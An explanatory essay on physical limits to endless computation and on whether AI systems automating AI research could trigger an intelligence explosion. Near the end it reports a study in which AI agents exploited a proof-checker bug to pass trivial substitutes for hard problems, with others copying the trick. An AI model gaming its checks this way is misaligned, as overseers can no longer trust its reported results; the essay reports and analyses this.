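Even a slow computer can perform an unlimited number of operations if it runs for ever, but its finite memory gives it only a finite number of possible states. A machine with three bits of memory, for example, has eight. If nothing outside affects it and each state determines the next, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps. From then on it repeats the same sequence for ever or stays in one state.

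The same is true of a machine with *n* bits, which has 2^*n* states, but it can take extremely long to repeat. A machine with just 300 bits has 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and going through them all at the speed of Lloyd's computer would take about 10³² years.

Information from outside can break the cycle, because the same state can then lead to different next states. A finite machine could therefore track a changing world for ever, as a learner must under the Big World Hypothesis. But on any fixed task, one of the machine's 2^*n* states performs at least as well as any other, and no further data or time can take the machine above that level unless its memory grows.

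### Dyson's plan for infinite thought

Thinking for ever on a finite supply of energy is possible only if the energy needed per thought keeps falling. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to do this in a universe that expands and cools for ever. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of, so it could move from flesh into a computer or a cloud of dust. He also assumed that a copy of a mind in a colder body would have the same thoughts, but at a speed proportional to its temperature.

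At half the temperature, each thought takes twice as long. The mind also has to get rid of the same entropy for each thought, which takes half as much heat. So it uses a quarter of the power and half the energy per thought. If it has a million thoughts at one temperature, another million at half that temperature, and so on, the energy adds up to

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

times the cost of the first million, although the thoughts never end.

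A body at a tenth of the temperature produces a hundredth of the heat, but Dyson calculated that the most it can radiate into space falls to a thousandth, so below a certain temperature it can no longer cool itself. His solution was hibernation, in which the mind sleeps between periods of thought while its body goes on radiating. In his main example, the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall in proportion to the age of the universe raised to the power −3/8.

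The table shows the result for a mind that starts today at 300 kelvin. It lists thinking time as how long the same thinking would take at the mind's original speed, in multiples of the universe's present age.

| Age of the universe (today = 1) | Temperature | Share of time awake | Thinking time so far | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | all | 0 | 100% |
| 256 | 37.5 K | 1/8 | 12 | 50% |
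| 65,536 | 4.7 K | 1/64 | 60 | 25% |
| 16.8 million | 0.6 K | 1/512 | 252 | 12.5% |

From each row to the next, the mind uses half its remaining energy and does four times as much thinking as in the stage before. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever in this way on about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives out in a few hours.

Thinking for ever wouldn't mean much if the mind had to keep erasing old memories to make room for new ones. A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms has a maximum size, so Dyson suggested an analog one, which stores information in a quantity that can vary smoothly, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, a civilisation could measure the angle to more and more digits, and the number of digits would grow with the logarithm of time. Dyson admitted that this severely restricts how quickly the civilisation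 could gain permanent knowledge, and his is the most optimistic serious plan for endless thought.

### A lowest temperature

In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the cause dark energy. In the simplest theory, dark energy is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes.

Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, showed that a cosmological constant would defeat Dyson's plan. Distant galaxies would recede so fast that light from beyond a horizon about 18 billion light-years away could never reach us. In about two trillion years, everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies would be invisible. The horizon also fills space with extremely faint radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, a temperature that never falls. To stay colder than that, a mind would have to run a refrigerator,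 which uses energy. Each thought would therefore require a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

This limit would not matter for a very long time. On the schedule in the table, the mind would cool to 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin when the universe was around 10⁹⁵ years old. By then it would have done as much thinking as it could do in about 10³² years at its original speed.

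Krauss and Starkman raised other objections that apply even without a cosmological constant. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually fail with nobody awake to mend it. They also argue that any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, because expansion in time carries distant matter away faster than gravity or machines can gather it. Finally, a finite object has a gap between its lowest energy state and the next. Once it is too cold to cross that gap, it stops processing information.

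Reversible computing needs no minimum energy per operation, but Krauss and Starkman argue that a mind with finite memory can't rely on it to keep learning, because taking in anything new means erasing something. Without erasing, the mind could only rearrange the same data for ever, which they don't count as life.

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) accepted the argument about energy gaps for digital minds but not for analog ones. His example was a living cloud of dust grains in space, an idea from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. The cloud expands as it cools, which gives each grain more possible states and leaves no fixed energy gap. Each time the cloud doubles in width, the number of states per grain grows 2.8 times, adding 1.5 bits per grain. The cloud's memory therefore has no maximum, though it again grows only logarithmically.

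Dyson's answer to the energy gap is plausible, but with a cosmological constant there is still a lowest temperature, so the cloud would eventually stop cooling. It also could never work as one mind if it grew wider than the horizon. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson's own 2004 conclusion that his plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

### At most 10¹²⁰ operations

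In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much a civilisation could compute in the whole future of a universe with a cosmological constant. They imagined machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Machines that travel more than half the distance to the horizon can't send anything back in time, so only an eighth of the volume is usable. Expansion also stretches the radiation on its way, which leaves on average an eighth of its energy. The civilisation therefore gets 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. (A correction for the matter in the universe today would roughly double this.)

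Dividing the uncorrected energy by the minimum needed to process one bit at the horizon's temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. That is about enough to find a 400-bit key by trying one key after another. If the machines stayed where they are and sent back only their results, they would be able to process about a sixth as many bits.

Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 months to two years, can't last more than 600 years. Compute for AI is growing faster. At 3.75-fold a year, it would go from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10¹²⁰ FLOP in about 160 years. Growth at that rate must therefore end within two centuries, even if machines could use all the matter within reach and get to it instantly.

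Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that if all the matter in the observable universe had been one computer since the Big Bang, it could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. He estimated that all the computers people had built by then had performed roughly 10³¹ operations. A quantum computer would need at least about 10¹²⁰ operations and 10⁹⁰ bits to simulate the universe directly, so no learner within the universe could hold a complete copy of it.

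### Whether dark energy is constant

The lowest temperature and the limit of 10¹²⁰ are both calculated on the assumption that dark energy never changes. Physicists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If *w* is exactly −1, the density is constant. If *w* is −0.9, the density falls by 19% each time distances between galaxies double. If *w* is below −1, dark energy grows denser as space expands.

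If dark energy's equation-of-state parameter is below −1, Krauss and Starkman found that the limits become much stricter, because the horizon gets hotter with time. If it is above −1, the lowest possible temperature would keep falling, and faster than Dyson's schedule requires. The reachable energy would still be finite unless dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, but Dyson needs only a finite supply. This would answer the temperature objection to his plan, but not the objections about alarm clocks and finite memory. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) gives a more pessimistic overview, in which life cannot continue forever under most theories of dark energy.

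The best evidence on whether *w* changes comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe made pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light-years. Astronomers use this distance as a ruler to measure how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

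In March 2025 the DESI team combined its measurements with those of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) reports a preference for dark energy that changes over time, at 3.1 standard deviations. In the best fits, dark energy has weakened in recent times. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a result this strong about once in 500 tries. Physicists usually wait for five standard deviations, or about one in 1.7 million, before claiming a discovery.

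When astronomers add observations of exploding stars, the result depends on which collection they use. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) lists preferences for dynamical dark energy of 2.8, 3.8 and 4.2 standard deviations for three collections. The team behind the collection that gave 4.2 recalibrated its data in late 2025, and the figure fell to 3.2.

*Baryon Acoustic Oscillations from a Different Angle* (Efstathiou, 2025) analysed the DESI distances differently and found no significant evidence that dark energy changes over time. Efstathiou argues that the DESI team's statistics give a misleading impression, and notes that some of the newer measurements agree better with constant dark energy than the earlier ones. DESI's own results are also close to the value for constant dark energy at the time they measure best, about five billion years ago, when *w* was −1.02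 ± 0.04. The case for change depends on comparing that period with earlier and later ones, where the measurements are weaker.

The evidence that dark energy is changing is strong enough that a cosmological constant isn't settled, but too weak to make Dyson's plan plausible again. Even a confirmed change would cover only the past several billion years, and no galaxy survey can show what dark energy will do over the next 10⁹⁵ years. If it is weakening now, it could level off at a low value, which would still set a lowest temperature.

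## AI systems that do AI research

Physical limits leave machines a great deal of room to improve, but they will use little of it if each gain takes much more work than the last. Until recently people did nearly all the research behind better AI, and companies could keep up with harder research only by hiring more people and buying more chips. An AI system that does the research might avoid this constraint, because each improvement to the system would also make it a better researcher. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion depends on this feedback loop. The loop will speed up if the AI researchers improve faster than the research gets harder, and otherwise it will die away.

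AI systems can already do AI research in a limited way. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better algorithms, found some that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Halving the training time would take about 70 successive 1% cuts.

### A loop with diminishing returns

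Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of compute. Better training algorithms and better training data raise it. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done so far. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles, while if *r* is 0.5, cumulative research has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

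Now suppose that AI systems as good as human researchers do all the work on a fixed number of chips. Once efficiency has doubled, the same chips can run twice as many of these systems, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for the next doubling = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) × time for the last.

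The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Research for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 × the last | 2 × the last | 1,023 years |
| 0.83 | 2.3 × | 1.15 × | 21 years |
| 1 | 2 × | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 × | 0.89 × | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.4 × | 0.71 × | 3.3 years |

With *r* equal to 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings take about 3.4 years in total, at which point efficiency becomes infinite.

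Efficiency has no ceiling in this model, and the value of *r* affects only the pace of growth. The number of doublings grows as log *t* when *r* is 0.5 and linearly when *r* is 1. Diminishing returns are present in every row, since each doubling takes more research than the one before. The feedback loop more than offsets them only if *r* is above 1.

The economist Charles Jones published the usual version of the model in 1995 to explain economic growth in general. He also allowed for researchers getting in each other's way, so that doubling the number working at once less than doubles what they get done. This makes the doubling times change more gradually, but the dividing line is still at *r* = 1.

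### Why a real system must leave the curve

Forethought estimates that software could improve by another 12 orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the tenth would take 16 days and the fortieth 43 seconds, which is too short to design, train and test a new model.

Most models of AI self-improvement treat it as continuous, but real improvements come in cycles, because a system can't use a better version of itself until that version exists. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a system improves at a yearly rate equal to the square of its ability, which starts at 1. If the improvement were continuous, its ability would become infinite after exactly one year. If it instead gets one upgrade at the end of each year, its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first four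 years. This growth is far faster than exponential, but the system's ability is finite in every year.

Infinite growth therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must shrink quickly enough. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, add up to two years, but the total for cycles of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, grows without limit. Ord considers it highly unlikely that cycles could become arbitrarily short. He concludes that if the loop does run away, growth would normally be faster than exponential but never infinite.

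Fixed hardware also limits what software can do, as it does for any machine with finite memory. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who examined the loop for Forethought in 2025, point out that *r* has to fall as the software approaches that limit. Growth then slows, and the curve becomes S-shaped.

Ord thinks the model can still be useful. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish very well until they run out of food, and the formula for the loop might hold for a thousandfold gain in efficiency before it failed. In the table, that gain takes ten years if *r* is 1 and 3.3 years if *r* is 2. The loop could therefore make a large difference to how soon machines reach a ceiling, although it can't remove that ceiling.

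### What the returns to research have been

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that research gets harder. It compares the number of researchers in several fields with the progress they made. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

The same numbers imply a high *r*, although they seem unfavorable to the loop. Over those four decades the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, which makes *r* about 5. If AI had done all the research, and if better chips had meant proportionally more AI researchers, each doubling would have taken only 57% as long as the one before. But chip companies also spent more and more on factories, so the increase in researchers doesn't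 explain all of the progress.

Chips may have better returns than software, but most recent work concentrates on software because its improvement cycle is much shorter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a company can use better software in the next round of research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

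The best data on software come from computer chess, where anyone can run old and new programs on the same machine and see which wins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At 0.83, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. But 1.1 is less than two standard errors away, and at that value each doubling would take 6% less time than the last.

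Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made similar estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges span 1, with much of the probability above it. They put little trust in the figures, because nobody has good records of how much research went into AI software or how much the software improved.

The second of these is easier to measure if the goal stays fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other researchers have tried to measure progress across all recent models and the whole process of making them, with estimates as high as tenfold a year.

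Research effort has grown quickly too. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, *r* would be 2.1. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the loop would speed up or slow down, even if AI could do everything that human researchers do.

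### Research also needs experiments

These estimates are also weak because AI companies added researchers and chips at the same time, so nobody knows how much of the progress came from each. This matters for a loop that runs on fixed hardware, where only the amount of thinking grows. Even a million AI researchers with good ideas would still need compute to test each new training method.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start, and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

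| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 35-fold |

If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of compute caps research output. At 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double output. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them more carefully.

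Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. These four companies did, and the estimate was 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher when the relative price of compute halves.

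They then changed one assumption. Researchers may need a number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those models were growing very quickly. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that people can't replace experiments at all. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

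The same 27 yearly records from four companies therefore support opposite conclusions. With the first estimate, an explosion needs only an *r* above 1. With the second, it would require progress to speed up even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity were exactly 1, between the two estimates, and labour and compute were equally important, *r* would have to be above 2.

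There is too little data to choose between these. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years in all four companies, but nobody knows whether it did.

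Researchers can save compute by testing ideas on small models. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size gives the right answer, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. This is a one-time gain unless AI systems keep getting better at predicting the behavior of large models from small ones. Testing on small models also fails for ideas that work only at large scale, and these may be common. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that improvements in algorithms had helped large models more than small ones.

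Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality counts only up to the amount of compute. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more compute. If real algorithms behaved even partly like this, AI systems that improved their own algorithms on fixed hardware would soon exhaust the possible gains.

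The need for human work can also limit the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that all have to be done. More efficient AI provides more labour for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only people can do. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. A hundredfold speedup would require their share to fall to a hundredth. The model with *r* leaves this out because it starts with AI that already matches people at everything.

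### When the loop includes money

A company with too few chips can buy more, and revenue from better AI may pay for them. The new chips then improve the AI further, as does better software. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues worked out in 2026 how several such feedback loops combine. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress speeds up by itself once the total passes 1. Loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would be enough together, although each would die away alone.

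This makes acceleration more likely than a study of software alone would suggest, but also slower, since part of it has to wait for factories and power stations to be built. The limit on electricity also applies here, because a loop that depends on adding more chips can't continue for long after the power supply stops growing.

### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

In 2026, AI companies published figures on their use of AI in research. In a September post, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and that staff thought Claude had made them about four times as productive. OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding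 models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The companies reported all these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much work Claude led. More code isn't necessarily more research, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but in METR's 2026 survey technical workers still estimated their gain at only 1.4 to 2 times.

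Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress. This is compatible with much faster programming. If programming took half of the researchers' time, doing it four times as fast would make the whole job only 1.6 times as fast. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that there was little sign of an intelligence explosion, and interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

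Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether AI progress would speed up by itself with a fixed number of people and chips. They multiplied *r* by the effect of better AI on research effort and by the effect of more efficient software on AI capability. They measured the last effect with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the feedback loop sustains itself when each extra point on the index raises research effort by 15%, because 4.5 points would then roughly double that effort.

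The best Claude model in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison scored 16 points more than the one Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for progress to accelerate by itself, though they think the loops are getting stronger.

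The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The next table varies only that rate and keeps the other assumptions, including that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Genewein and colleagues mention an estimate of sixfold, which would put the loop almost exactly at the threshold. Tenfold would put it above. But a fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% a point, below every figure in the table. Most likely, AI was helping AI research in 2026 without yet making progress feed on itself, but a modest error in two uncertain numbers could reverse that conclusion.

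The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones. Past progress with partial automation can't show what would happen if AI took over the remaining work, so forecasts differ. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

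The gains may also be narrow. AI improves fastest at work that software can grade, which includes much of the work of making AI more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its other abilities hardly change, because those depend on data that this work doesn't produce. Gains in algorithms may also come in spurts. If a program that moves data around a chip already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed, AI can double its speed once and then has to find something else to improve.

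### Thorstad's case against runaway improvement

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion needs fast growth to continue for a very long time, that such growth is rare, and that anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence. His reasons are that good ideas get harder to find, a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and physical limits eventually stop every kind of growth. He adds that in many fields, huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet also expects constraints or diminishing returns to prevent runaway improvement.

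The argument that ideas get harder to find is weaker than it looks. Research on chips became 18 times as labour-intensive and still had an *r* of about 5. The loop fails only if research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows, and the estimates for software don't show that.

His point about slow parts of a process is much stronger, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate supports it. A defender can answer that AI will find ways around each obstacle, as people often have, but this remains speculative until someone measures how well researchers can do with fewer experiments.

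Nearly everyone agrees with Thorstad about physical limits, and Ord says he isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in literally infinite growth. The disagreement is about how far away the limits are. Eth and Davidson argue that humans are unlikely to be close to the maximum level of intelligence, because they are merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of that maximum. This is a good reason to expect room for improvement, but it isn't evidence of how hard the next steps are.

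Even if Thorstad is right about computing power and performance, the loop could continue, because it needs only more AI labour, and more efficient software provides that even if no single system becomes cleverer. But the loop would achieve less. Suppose it made software a thousand times as efficient before it died away. At about 15 points on the Epoch index for each factor of ten, that would add 45 points, or about three years of progress at the recent pace. That gain would be dramatic if it arrived within a few months, but far from infinite.

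Thorstad therefore has a good case against growth that runs for dozens of doublings, but a weaker one against a burst of five or ten. Many people who worry about an intelligence explosion would consider a burst of that size enough to justify their concern.

### Harder research, borrowed concepts and unreliable tests

Genewein and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion seriously and discuss several things that could hold the loop back. They aren't very worried that research gets harder. They point out that training more human researchers takes years and a lot of money, while running 18 times as many artificial ones takes only more compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run that many after about 15 months.

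The comparison with chips is too favourable, though. For chips, 18 times the effort was enough for about 21 doublings, because *r* was about 5. If *r* is 1 for software, the same increase in effort is enough for only about four. Genewein and colleagues also limit their argument to the thinking part of research, since artificial researchers still have to run experiments and wait for the results, some of them in the physical world.

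Genewein and colleagues call another obstacle the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, so they pick up concepts such as force and energy that people have already worked out. They ask what a modern model would achieve if its training text contained only science from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. If so, AI could do human research at enormous speed and still run out of concepts. It would then have to form new ones from raw observations and test them against the world, which would slow the loop to the pace of experimental science.

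Nobody has shown that the barrier exists. In 2026, AI systems produced mathematics that goes beyond what people had proved, but a proof can be new without containing a new concept, so these results don't show whether there is a barrier. The barrier may also matter less for AI research than for physics. Genewein and colleagues note that most of the past growth in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes, and only a little from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A loop could make small changes for a long time before it needed a new idea.

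The most serious obstacle on their list is the difficulty of testing systems that are better than their judges. AI systems that do AI research need a way to identify which changes are improvements. Suppose one proposed change in a thousand helps, and a test wrongly approves 1% of the others. For every good change that passes, about ten bad ones pass too. If research gets harder and only one change in ten thousand helps, the same test approves about a hundred bad changes for each good one. More AI researchers would produce more proposals without improving these odds, so tests must become more accurate as useful changes become rarer.

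A capable system may also learn to pass the test without doing the work. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of AI agents tried to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on problems they hadn't been able to solve. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

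Proof checking is one of the most reliable kinds of marking, and it still failed because of one software mistake. General intelligence is much harder to mark. People can't compare a system's answers with their own once it is better than they are, and they can't read millions of results. AI can help write new tests and watch for cheating, as some of the agents at the conference did without being asked. But anyone who relies on AI judges needs a way to check their judgments.

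This is less of a problem in some parts of AI research. A computer can measure exactly whether a new training method lowers a model's loss on unseen text. The loop should therefore work best for efficiency, where success can be measured numerically, and worst for qualities such as good judgement in unfamiliar situations. An AI company could make its models cheaper to train and run every month while becoming less certain whether their judgement was improving.
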